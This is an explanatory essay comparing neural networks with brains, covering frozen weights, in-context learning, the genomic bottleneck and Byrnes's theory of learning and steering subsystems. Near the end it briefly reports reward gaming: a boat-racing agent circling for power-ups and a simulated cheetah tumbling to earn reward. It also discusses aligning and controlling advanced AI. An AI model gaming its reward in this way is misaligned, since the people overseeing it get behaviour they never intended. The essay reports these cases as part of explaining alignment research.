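# Brain analogies for machine learning: what is fixed, what changes with experience, and whether the comparison transfers to AI

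## What is fixed and what changes in a neural network and in a brain?

Brain analogies for machine learning compare the parts of an artificial neural network with the parts of a living nervous system. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic units and the numbers that connect them. Today's widely used chatbots and coding assistants run on very large networks of this kind, called large language models. Engineers took the word "neural" from biology, and researchers still use biology to explain how these systems store knowledge and adapt to new tasks. Some liken a model's stored numbers to genes, some to the connections between nerve cells, and others to one particular region of the brain. Each comparison implies a different answer to whether today's models can learn from experience as people do.

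### One unit with two weights

Consider a single artificial unit with two inputs. The unit multiplies each input by a number that belongs to that connection and adds the results. The numbers on the connections are the weights, which engineers also call parameters. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and inputs of 2 and 1, the unit produces 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. That result is its activation. (Most units then pass the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero, but this does not affect the point here.)

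Suppose the correct answer for this input was 2, so the unit fell short by 0.8. Training raises each weight by the product of the error, the input on that connection, and a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16, to 0.66, and the second by 0.08, to 0.28. The same input now yields 1.6, which halves the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. Networks with many layers also need an algorithm called backpropagation to work out how much each weight deep inside the network contributed to the error.

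After training stops, new inputs of 1 and 3 give the unit an activation of 0.66 + 0.84 = 1.5. If the inputs are 2 and 1 again, the activation returns to 1.6. The activation changes with the inputs, but the weights stay the same, and the unit stores nothing about earlier inputs.

A language model has billions of weights, and it also keeps temporary traces of the text it processes. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, the system saves two lists of activations for each token, called keys and values, and uses them when processing later tokens. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) distinguishes "activation memory", which is stored in these keys and values, from "parametric memory", which is stored in the weights. New text can inform an answer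 through activation memory without any update to the weights.

### The life of a language model

A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. Developers start with random weights, feed the network text and have it predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to the interviewer, Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 podcast. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the same weights further. They train the model on narrower material, such as examples of good answers, or by reward, where a person or an automatic check scores the model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both phases are in-weights learning, which means learning by changing the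 weights.

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). After the freeze, conversations with users do not change the weights. A company may train a new version on feedback it collects, but it does this separately and releases the result as an update.

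Besides its weights, a deployed model can use its context window, the text it can consult directly while it produces an answer. The window holds the user's messages, the model's own replies, and any documents or instructions that the software adds. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a limit of a million tokens for the company's current flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a long conversation nears the limit, the software has the model summarize it and replaces the full text with the summary, which may lose details. The window is cleared when the session ends.

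Many products greet a returning user by name without changing the model's weights, because they store information outside the model. Claude, for example, writes notes during one conversation, and the software inserts them into the context window at the start of the next. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by how long an adaptation lasts. Some adapt only within a session, some carry information across sessions in an external store, and some change their own parameters after release. Only the last kind involves in-weights learning, and they describe it as still under research, while the other two are in wide use.

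### Learning with the weights held still

A model's behavior can change a great deal within a session. For example, if the context window pairs "strawberry" with "red" and "banana" with "yellow" and then offers "plum", a large language model will readily infer that it should supply a color (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025, *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*). This is called in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using examples or instructions in the context window, with no change to its weights.

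The same researchers gave small transformers the task of sorting items with two features into two categories. A network with random weights could not use the 32 labeled examples in its context. The researchers trained another network on 12,000 different sorting tasks of the same general kind and then froze its weights, and it solved new tasks from the examples alone. When they restricted its access to the contextual information, it performed worse on new items. So in-context learning is itself a product of in-weights learning. Gradient descent over many tasks produces a network that can adapt to a new task through its activations.

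The idea is older than language models. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces it to researchers who advocated "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, and cites a 2001 demonstration in which a network with feedback connections learned to fit new mathematical functions from examples in its input.

### Why deployed weights are frozen

Developers freeze weights because of how they distribute and check their products, not because the mathematics requires it. The two-weight unit above could keep adjusting its weights after every input, as long as someone supplied the right answers.

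A very large number of people use the same set of weights, and as long as those weights stay fixed, every copy of the model gives the same probabilities for the same input. Copies that learned separately would become different from one another, and a single shared model that learned from everyone would pass one user's influence on to all the others. Safety testing also depends on fixed weights, because its results stay valid as long as users receive the model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that the effects of training a model to refuse harmful requests are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so further learning could erode them. Continued learning also faces a technical obstacle called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. *Teaching AI to learn*, published in Transformer,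 warns that with enough updates, even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its initial training.

Freezing a model offers less assurance in practice than in principle, because outsiders often have to trust that the model has stayed frozen. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 companies that develop or host models, and found none that fully linked the version being served to the version that was evaluated.

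Some companies update their models far more often than the usual few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says it releases new versions of its text-completion model throughout the day and trains on which suggestions users accept. It reports releasing a new version of its coding agent, Composer, every five hours. The learning still happens in a separate training system between versions, and each version stays fixed while people use it. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, describes this separation as "mostly desirable" for many practical purposes, though it hinders systems that should accumulate knowledge over time.

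*SoftModel* (2026) points out that designers choose the number of units and the pattern of connections before training begins, and that neither changes afterward. Training changes the strength of the connections.

### The brain's side

A human brain contains tens of billions of nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron sends signals as spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along its output fiber to synapses, its junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Synaptic strength plays a role similar to that of a weight in an artificial network, and firing rate plays a role similar to that of an activation.

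In the brain, both the synapses and the physical wiring change. *Hallmarks of Brain Plasticity* defines synaptic plasticity as a synapse's ability to change over time through use or disuse. *Heterosynaptic plasticity-induced modulation of synapses* describes connections in the cortex as extremely dynamic, with continuing rewiring that is thought to serve learning and memory. The brain therefore has no fixed wiring diagram, unlike ordinary artificial networks.

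The hippocampus, deep in each temporal lobe, quickly stores new episodes, such as where a person parked this morning, while the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, slowly builds up general knowledge. Working memory is the small amount of information a person holds in mind for seconds while using it, such as a phone number they are about to dial.

The brain keeps learning throughout life. Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2005) call plasticity the "normal ongoing state" of the nervous system across the life span. In normal development, the closest thing to a freeze is the end of a critical period, a stretch of early life when experience shapes some part of the brain unusually strongly. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found the classic example in the visual cortex soon after birth. *Toward reframing brain-social dynamics* acknowledges that critical periods seem to conflict with lifelong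 plasticity. But a critical period limits only one form of change in one area, and adults whose visual cortex settled long ago still learn languages and faces. Brain damage can come closer to a freeze. *Nested Learning* (2025) likens a deployed language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

### Three mappings

The oldest version of the analogy compares units to neurons and weights to synapses, but it does not establish what the context window and pretraining correspond to. People have proposed three answers.

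Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compare the weights to a genome. Their example is the water flea *Daphnia*. When a flea detects chemical traces of predators, it grows a protective helmet and a tail spine, and a flea with exactly the same genes in safe water does not. The genes stay fixed and the body responds to a cue, much as a model's weights stay fixed and its output responds to the prompt. On this view pretraining stands in for evolution, and in-context learning for everything an organism does to adapt within its own lifetime. (Biologists call this capacity "plasticity" too, in a much wider sense than synaptic plasticity.)

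Russin and colleagues treat in-weights learning as analogous to synaptic change, and in-context learning as closer to the patterns of neural activity that many researchers think underlie working memory. Anthropic's documentation makes the same comparison in passing when *Context windows* calls the window a "working memory" for the model. A calculation by Patel seems to support it. Llama 3's 70 billion weights amount to about 0.07 bits of storage for each token of pretraining text, whereas the saved activations take up about 320 kilobytes for each token in the context window, some 35 million times as much. That figure overstates the difference, because the system computes the saved activations from the text and the weights, and they cannot hold more information about a token than the token itself carries. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the gap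 is a few hundredfold. That is still large, and it fits Karpathy's remark that knowledge in the weights is a "hazy recollection" while text in the window is directly accessible.

The remaining view assigns the two kinds of learning to two regions of the brain. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) starts from complementary learning systems, the neuroscience theory that brains need both a fast learner and a slow one. The paper compares the weights to the neocortex and in-context learning to the hippocampus. Fine-tuning then resembles consolidation, in which the hippocampus replays memories during sleep and gradually trains the neocortex. The paper also includes working memory on the hippocampal side of the comparison, so its view is not clearly separate from that of Russin and colleagues.

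| Name | The weights are like | The context window is like | Changing the weights is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome mapping | the genome | experience within one lifetime | evolution over generations |
| Synapse mapping | synapses | working memory | a person's lasting learning |
| Cortex mapping | the neocortex | the hippocampus | slow cortical learning, with fine-tuning as consolidation |

People switch easily between these mappings. In one interview with Patel, Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", compares the saved activations to working memory, and describes a waking day as a growing context window that sleep distills into the brain's weights. He adds that language models have no equivalent of that last step, which conflicts with the claim that fine-tuning is already a form of consolidation. The dispute is partly about whose experience goes into the training. Developers can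 fine-tune a model on anything they choose, but in ordinary use the content of a particular session does not enter the weights.

The mappings have different implications for a model with frozen weights. If the weights are a genome, freezing them matters little, since animals learn without rewriting their genes, and a long enough context could in principle hold a lifetime of learning. If the weights are synapses, a frozen model resembles a person who forgets each new experience once it is out of mind. Under the cortex mapping, the model has both memory stores but cannot transfer information from one to the other.

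### Four tests for a mapping

This analogy is loose enough to fit almost any evidence unless someone specifies in advance what would count against it. Four questions cover most of what needs to be specified.

In-weights learning changes a network's connections, while in-context learning changes only its activations. This makes it awkward to compare weights to the cortex and in-context learning to the hippocampus, because the hippocampus stores episodes largely by changing its own synapses. Comparing weights to the genome is awkward for a different reason. A genome holds far too little information to list a brain's connections, a gap known as the genomic bottleneck, while a model's weights specify all of its connections.

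A change in the weights persists until further training overwrites it. Text in the context window lasts for the session, which may be a few seconds or, for an automated agent, many hours. Human working memory fades within seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it. A hippocampal memory can last into the next day.

Neural networks and brains may change by different rules. Gradient descent measures a network's error and calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce it. Evolution has no such signal for individual genes and works through variation and selection among whole organisms. Neuroscientists don't know whether synapses follow anything like gradient descent. The rule behind in-context learning in language models is also uncertain. Karpathy thinks a network may run something like a small gradient descent inside its layers. He cites work in which researchers set a transformer's weights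 by hand to do this, but he doesn't claim to know that language models do it.

Two mechanisms can differ in every physical detail and still solve the same problem, and Ku and colleagues base their comparison on this. Evolutionary theory holds that a trait should become fixed in the genes when the environment is stable, and stay flexible when the environment varies and offers reliable cues. In small transformers, they found that stable tasks similarly favored in-weights learning, while changeable tasks with reliable examples favored in-context learning. This result supports the idea that the mechanisms serve similar purposes, but it gives no reason to expect that weights store information as genes do, or that gradient descent searches as natural selection does.

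## How much of the brain is specified before any experience?

A genome could hold a complete list of connections for a small enough nervous system. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which needs one bit for each of 302 × 302 ordered pairs, or about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters. Because DNA uses four letters, each one carries two bits, which gives the genome about 200 million bits, more than two thousand times what the table requires.

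The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion letters, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or under a gigabyte. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) puts the brain at 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, or at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹. Listing the target of every synapse would therefore take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), with Zador as a senior author, counted only the cortex, which has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and still arrived at 10¹⁵ bits or more, compared with roughly 10⁹ for the genome.

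Both counts are rough. The wiring count leaves out the strength of each synapse, which would add a few bits per synapse. The genome count treats all of the DNA as available for wiring the brain, though it also encodes the liver and the immune system. Correcting either count would widen the gap.

A genome must encode rules for building the wiring. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" describes a grid of any size. Other rules depend on molecules on the surfaces of neurons, which growing fibers use to find their destinations. A genome can also specify one small circuit and repeat it many times, as seems to happen in the cortex.

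An arbitrary wiring diagram, one with no pattern, takes 37 bits per synapse to specify. Regular wiring can have a much shorter description, just as a short program can print a million digits of pi. So although animals cannot inherit most of their synapses one by one, they may still inherit much of the behavior those synapses produce.

### Zador's case that most animal behavior is innate

Zador argues that animals inherit most of their abilities, partly because those abilities appear so quickly. One system that answers questions about images trained on more than ten million labeled examples. To collect that many, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year. Leading machine learning researchers concluded that children must rely mainly on unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in raw sensory input without labels. Zador doubts that this is enough,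 because other animals have far less time to learn than children do. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, foals are walking a few hours after they are born, and squirrels need only a few months before they leap between trees.

An ability that appears early could come from very fast learning, so the essay's best evidence for innate behavior is an experiment that controls for upbringing. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raised pups of the other, the pups grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

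Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. If two species reach the same adult ability, but one has 98% of it at birth while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest, the first will outcompete the second because more of its members survive that month and its generations are shorter. Shuvaev and colleagues simulated a similar contest, in which an organism's chance of survival depended on how well it performed a task. Organisms with innate skill displaced the learners within several dozen generations. They note that their simulation does not explain why mammals spend so long helpless after birth. The advantage of innate skill shrinks when the world changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

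"Most" is a judgment here, since Zador gives no way of counting behaviors. The claim is easy to accept for insects and harder for people, whom Zador calls an outlier because of their long immaturity. (The essay also observes that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. That was fair in 2019 and is now out of date, but nothing in the argument about animals depends on it.)

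Zador suspects that the small size of the genome is an advantage as well as a constraint. A network with many adjustable numbers can memorize its training examples and then fail on new ones, and engineers often prevent this by keeping the network simple. A genome that can pass on only general wiring rules might have the same effect. As evidence that genomes could be larger, Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. This evidence is weak, because much of the variation in genome size between species comes from repeated stretches of DNA that add little information.

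### A small network that generates a larger one

Simple rules produce grids and repeated modules, but a spider needs much more than that to build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a description much smaller than the wiring itself could produce a network with a specific skill.

The study used two kinds of artificial network. The larger one does the task. For recognizing handwritten digits, it has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), a middle layer of 800 units, and 10 outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers in all. The smaller one, called the genomic network, receives no images. Every unit in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The genomic network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. For example, for the connection from the pixel in row 5, column 12 to the 300th unit of the middle layer, it receives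 the codes for 5, 12 and 300 and returns a weight. Running it on every pair fills in the large network. The labels represent the surface molecules that guide connections between real neurons.

The researchers start the large network with random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images. They then train the genomic network to predict the resulting weights from the labels, overwrite the large network's weights with those predictions, and train the large network on images again. They repeat this cycle 500 times. Because the genomic network has too few parameters to memorize the weights, its predictions preserve only the regularities in them, and the large network gradually reaches a solution that is both accurate and easy to describe.

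The table gives their results on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. A network with random weights scores about 10% on both tasks.

| Task | Size of the large network | Compression | Accuracy before the large network's own training | Accuracy after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
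| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

At 1,038-fold compression, the "genome" consists of 613 numbers. The scores come from testing large networks on held-out images just after the genomic network generated their weights. The skill still came from data, because 500 rounds of training on digits had shaped the genomic network, much as ancestors' survival shapes a newborn's genome. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the generated weights as a control, accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on where each weight went, not just on the overall mix of large and small weights.

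The first test did not support Zador's idea that a bottleneck extracts generally useful wiring. The team trained the compressed digit network on images of clothing in the same format. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network that started from random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers think this happened because both image sets are too simple to require general knowledge about images.

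The results were more favorable for a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Ordinary transfer, which uses all of that network's weights as the starting point for learning to read house numbers in street photographs, cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Transfer through the genomic network worked equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. When the team transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes and the uncompressed version in 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. This pattern makes sense because early layers of an image network tend to respond to edges and textures, which occur everywhere, while late layers tend to respond to the particular categories in the training set. It also limits how much of the benefit can be credited to the bottleneck. On CIFAR-10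 itself, the compressed network had a head start but afterward improved no faster than a randomly initialized network that had reached the same score.

The method also worked when networks learned from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters kept nearly all its skill at compressions of up to about 3,500-fold. In another task, a simulated cheetah was rewarded for running forward fast. Without compression, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally from the first attempt. When simulated gravity was raised by half, both versions did poorly at first, but the compressed one recovered within several hundred attempts, much sooner than the uncompressed one.

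The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out much of biological development. In an embryo, cells divide and migrate, nerve fibers grow toward their targets, and chance affects the outcome, whereas the genomic network fills in a table the same way every time. Each unit starts with a unique label, and the model does not explain how a cell would acquire one. The researchers also designed the large network's layout by hand and gave each layer its own genomic network. They let the weights learned in one generation feed directly into the genome of the next, which is Lamarckian rather than Darwinian inheritance. They argue that selection can reach a similar result more slowly. If learning a skill quickly helps animals survive, selection will favor genes that supply more of the skill from birth, an idea known as the Baldwin effect.

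The compression is also much smaller than the brain's. It was a few thousandfold at most, while the human genome would need a hundred thousandfold to a millionfold. Larger networks may allow higher ratios, because label length grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. Ten bits can label 1,024 units, and 34 are enough for the 10¹⁰ neurons of the cortex. A small genomic network could therefore address every pair of neurons in a cortex, but nobody has shown that the resulting cortex would perform any task well.

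### Navigation cells and brain tissue in a dish

The hippocampus is one of the best-studied examples of wiring that works early. It contains place cells, which each fire when the animal is in a particular spot and together form a map of its surroundings. Muessig, Hauser and colleagues recorded these cells in rat pups from the age of 16 days, when the pups begin to explore (*Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties*, 2016). Like adult place cells, the pups' cells formed a new map in an unfamiliar place and restored the old map in a familiar place even when some of the usual cues were missing.

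Other navigation cells mature at particular ages. Head-direction cells, which act like a compass, are adult-like in pups of 15 to 16 days, according to the 2014 review *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across a floor, mature later. The 2015 study *A Developmental Switch in Place Cell Accuracy Coincides with Grid Cell Maturation* found very few at 20 to 21 days and an adult proportion at 22 to 23. The place-cell map is most accurate near walls before weaning and equally accurate throughout the space afterward.

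Zador cites the pups' maps as evidence of an innate scaffold with learned contents. The maps fit that description, but the pups had already had days of touch, smell and movement before anyone recorded a map. *Vestibular activity and cognitive development in children* reports that pups first venture out of the nest at 10 to 11 days and open their eyes at 15. Their brains need very little experience to start making maps, but the recordings cannot show that they need none.

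Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. They have no eyes, ears or body attached, so they come close to the condition of a brain before any experience. Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues, in *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, placed slices of human organoids on chips with 26,400 recording sites and followed the spikes of individual neurons. The tissue was mostly quiet, with bursts of activity lasting a few hundred milliseconds. In eight organoids, an average of 28% of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and they tended to fire in a consistent order across bursts. When the team randomized the spike times while preserving average firing rates, the order disappeared.

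Van der Molen and colleagues found the same kind of sequence in mouse organoids and in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in flat cultures of mouse cortical neurons that had been separated and allowed to reconnect at random. The sequences therefore seem to require the architecture that tissue builds as it develops, not just neurons. In the version published in Nature Neuroscience in 2025, they conclude that this architecture, rather than experience, gives rise to the sequences.

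The university's announcement, UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions for understanding the world* (2025), makes a larger claim, and in it the senior researcher, Tal Sharf, speaks of an "operating system". A repeating order of spikes is much less than an instruction about the world, and nobody has linked any of the organoid sequences to an object, a place or an action. Later experience may create such links, which is how Sharf's group describes the sequences' potential. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a 2026 review, cautions that organoid activity is immature and simplified, and that the tissue lacks the long-range inputs of a real brain. Organoids have no sensory experience, but their neurons still fire, and that firing could strengthen some connections over months of growth.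 The genes therefore need not have specified the sequences directly.

### Rewired ferrets and critical periods

Experiments that change an animal's early input show that what an area of cortex does depends partly on the signals it receives. Ferrets are born while fibers from their eyes are still growing toward their targets. From the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets to divert some of these fibers into the brain's relay station for sound, which passes signals on to the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex of these animals came to respond to light, and many preferred edges at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. The cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in a normal visual cortex. In a later experiment, the group rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one place for a sound and another for a light.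 When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the place for light.

The source of the signals therefore determines much of what a patch of cortex comes to do, but the cortex is not a blank slate. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, and if the two begin with nearly the same circuit, either could learn to process images. This arrangement would also suit a small genome, which would need to describe the circuit only once.

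A cat's visual cortex has a critical period early in life, when it depends on visual experience. Hubel and Wiesel sewed one eye of a kitten shut for its first few months. When they opened it, most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye, and the kitten was nearly blind through the one that had been closed. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had little effect. Hubel and Wiesel also found cells with adult-like preferences in very young kittens that had never seen patterns, so some of the wiring was present at the start and deprivation destroyed it. Loss after deprivation shows that the brain needs experience to keep a circuit, but not whether experience created it.

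### A learner and a fixed teacher

Evidence for innate behavior and evidence that experience shapes the cortex come from different parts of the brain. Fleeing from a shadow overhead depends on circuits in the brainstem, while the ferret experiments concern the cortex. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has built a theory on this difference, and Adam Marblestone's essay in *Asterisk* explains it for a general audience.

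Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether they "learn from scratch", meaning that their contents start out random or empty and become useful only as the animal learns during its lifetime. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome mostly fixes its circuits. These circuits run reflexes such as vomiting and shivering, and send the learning subsystem signals that act as rewards and corrections. Marblestone compares the arrangement to a learner with a teacher inside the same brain. On this account, squirrels and people have similar cortices, and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their hypothalamus and brainstem reward different things.

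*Two subsystems*, the third post of an online series that Byrnes last revised in January 2026, explains why the hardwired part of the brain that guides learning needs its own sensory processing. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a hawk. The genome cannot attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will respond to dark shapes. A separate visual area in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, has hardwired detectors for such shapes, and evolution can connect those directly to the circuits for running away. Many researchers have regarded the two visual systems as redundant, an accident of evolution, but on Byrnes's theory each has a job that the other could not do.

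The same difficulty applies to anything an animal has to learn about. For example, people feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, but no gene can refer to a colleague. Byrnes proposes that a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, probably in the striatum and neighboring areas, solves this problem. Each receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one particular reaction of the steering subsystem. Connections that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken.

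Byrnes's most developed example is laughter. He thinks that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when a young animal detects mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling. An assessor learns which patterns in the cortex come before the laugh. As the child's understanding grows, those patterns come to include peekaboo and eventually jokes, which no hardwired detector could recognize. The assessor's prediction feeds back to the steering subsystem, so a learned idea can trigger an inherited reaction.

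### Evidence and objections

Recent maps of the mouse brain support the division. Researchers sorted millions of brain cells into types by which genes were active in them, and found the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons but repeats much the same types across its areas. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this with Byrnes's theory. A general learning machine grows by adding copies of a standard part, while a collection of special-purpose reflexes and drives needs new parts for each one. Swallowing alone requires coordinating dozens of muscles and adjusting breathing. Chen and Macosko add that the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's within about six million years, which is easier to explain if growth required more copies and little new genetic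 information.

Chen and Macosko are not fully independent sources. They thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, and one of the cell maps came from their own research groups. The maps are solid, but cell variety is indirect evidence. It suggests where evolution produced specialized parts, but doesn't show whether those parts supply rewards or whether the cortex starts out random.

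Some evidence about rewards comes from stimulating cells. In rodents, activating specific neurons in these deep regions produces thirst, itch, nausea or a state resembling loneliness. In human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced sudden despair and shame. In songbirds, rewards can depend on something learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and as it practices, its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each connected to its own compartment of a learning center called the mushroom body, so even a tiny brain has many separate teaching signals. These findings fit Byrnes's theory, but none is specific evidence for Thought Assessors, and Marblestone writes that the details are far from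 validated.

The weakest point in Byrnes's theory is the claim that the cortex and hippocampus start from scratch. He describes the early output of the learning subsystem as random and useless to the animal. But rat pups have a working map system in the hippocampus soon after they open their eyes, and human forebrain tissue produces ordered sequences of activity without any sensory input. Zador, whose emphasis is nearly the opposite, holds that innate circuits in the cortex prepare human infants for faces and language. Byrnes accepts that genes specify the learning subsystem's layout and learning rules, so he could reply that place cells may result from that layout, as an image network's preference for nearby pixels does, and carry no knowledge of any particular place. The disagreement would become sharper if someone found cortical neurons that responded to a specific thing, such as a snake,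 before any experience could have taught them to. Finding none would not settle it, because some innate circuits mature late.

The drives that act as the teacher are not entirely fixed either, since puberty, body fat and changes in social rank all alter their strength. Chen and Macosko liken these changes to updating a few settings in a program, in contrast to the widespread adjustment of connections in the cortex. The comparison is plausible for hunger, where a shortage of food raises the value of eating, but less certain for social drives, which researchers understand much less well.

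Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems by what each part does and treats neither as older. He argues that insects have both. This differs from the old "triune brain" theory, in which a reptilian core lies beneath an emotional layer and a rational one. Biologists have discarded that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers, and Byrnes agrees that it was wrong.

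### What a fixed teacher would mean for AI

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward, using scores assigned by a rule called the reward function. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it found all its strategies by pursuing that score. The same method learns Go when given that game's rules and rewards. Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem the organism's reward function, with a long list of pains and pleasures in place of a single score.

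If they are right, the ability to learn does not determine which drives a system has. Byrnes applies this to AI that works like a brain. He suggests that some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for any capable learner. Human social instincts such as compassion and guilt seem optional, because some people who lack them are otherwise highly competent. Developers could also install drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects developers to install drives of this last kind by default, and to include humane drives only if researchers work out how ours operate and persuade them to do so.

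A reward function does not dictate goals, however, in brains or in machines. It affects which behavior gets stronger, and learners find ways to earn reward that its designer did not intend. People eat refined sugar because a drive that once led their ancestors to scarce calories still rewards sweetness. An AI system trained to play a boat-racing game learned to score more by circling to collect power-ups than by finishing the race. Shuvaev's cheetah also earned reward in an unintended way, by tumbling. It stopped tumbling when the researchers constrained its starting weights without changing the reward, so what a system learns to pursue can also depend on what it inherits. One simulated cheetah is slim evidence, but the picture of teacher and learner tends to hide the role of inheritance.

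The parallel is looser still for language models, because reward enters only in fine-tuning, after pretraining has shaped the weights. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. Because this second network is also learned, it can respond to concepts such as politeness that the hypothalamus could not represent. It doesn't have to connect instincts to ideas, as the Thought Assessors do, though it can learn people's preferences wrongly. People also keep learning from hunger and shame throughout their lives, while a language model with frozen weights receives no further reward after release.

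Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems are hard to align with human intentions partly because developers add a simple objective late, whereas evolution supplied many opposing drives that check one another. Their own examples of sugar, drugs and social media weaken this argument, because all three exploit human drives even though humans have a rich set of them.

How much of this applies to real systems depends on what future AI looks like. Byrnes thinks that language models will not reach general intelligence and that developers will eventually build something closer to a brain, which learns continually from rewards. Marblestone concedes that if language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. He finds some promise in Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that maternal instinct, through which a helpless baby influences a much more capable adult,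 might be a model for controlling advanced AI. Byrnes's theory would at least indicate where to look for the circuits behind maternal instinct. Marblestone warns that even a complete understanding of those circuits might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

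## Is pretraining more like evolution or like a childhood?

A newborn animal inherits a body plan, a set of drives and a partly wired brain, whereas a language model begins pretraining with random weights. Pretraining therefore has to supply what animals inherit as well as what they learn after birth. Some people compare it with evolution, and others with the years in which a child learns about the world. If pretraining resembles a childhood, language models are very slow learners, because they need an enormous quantity of text. If it resembles evolution, a fair comparison with human learning starts only after pretraining.

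### The evolution reading

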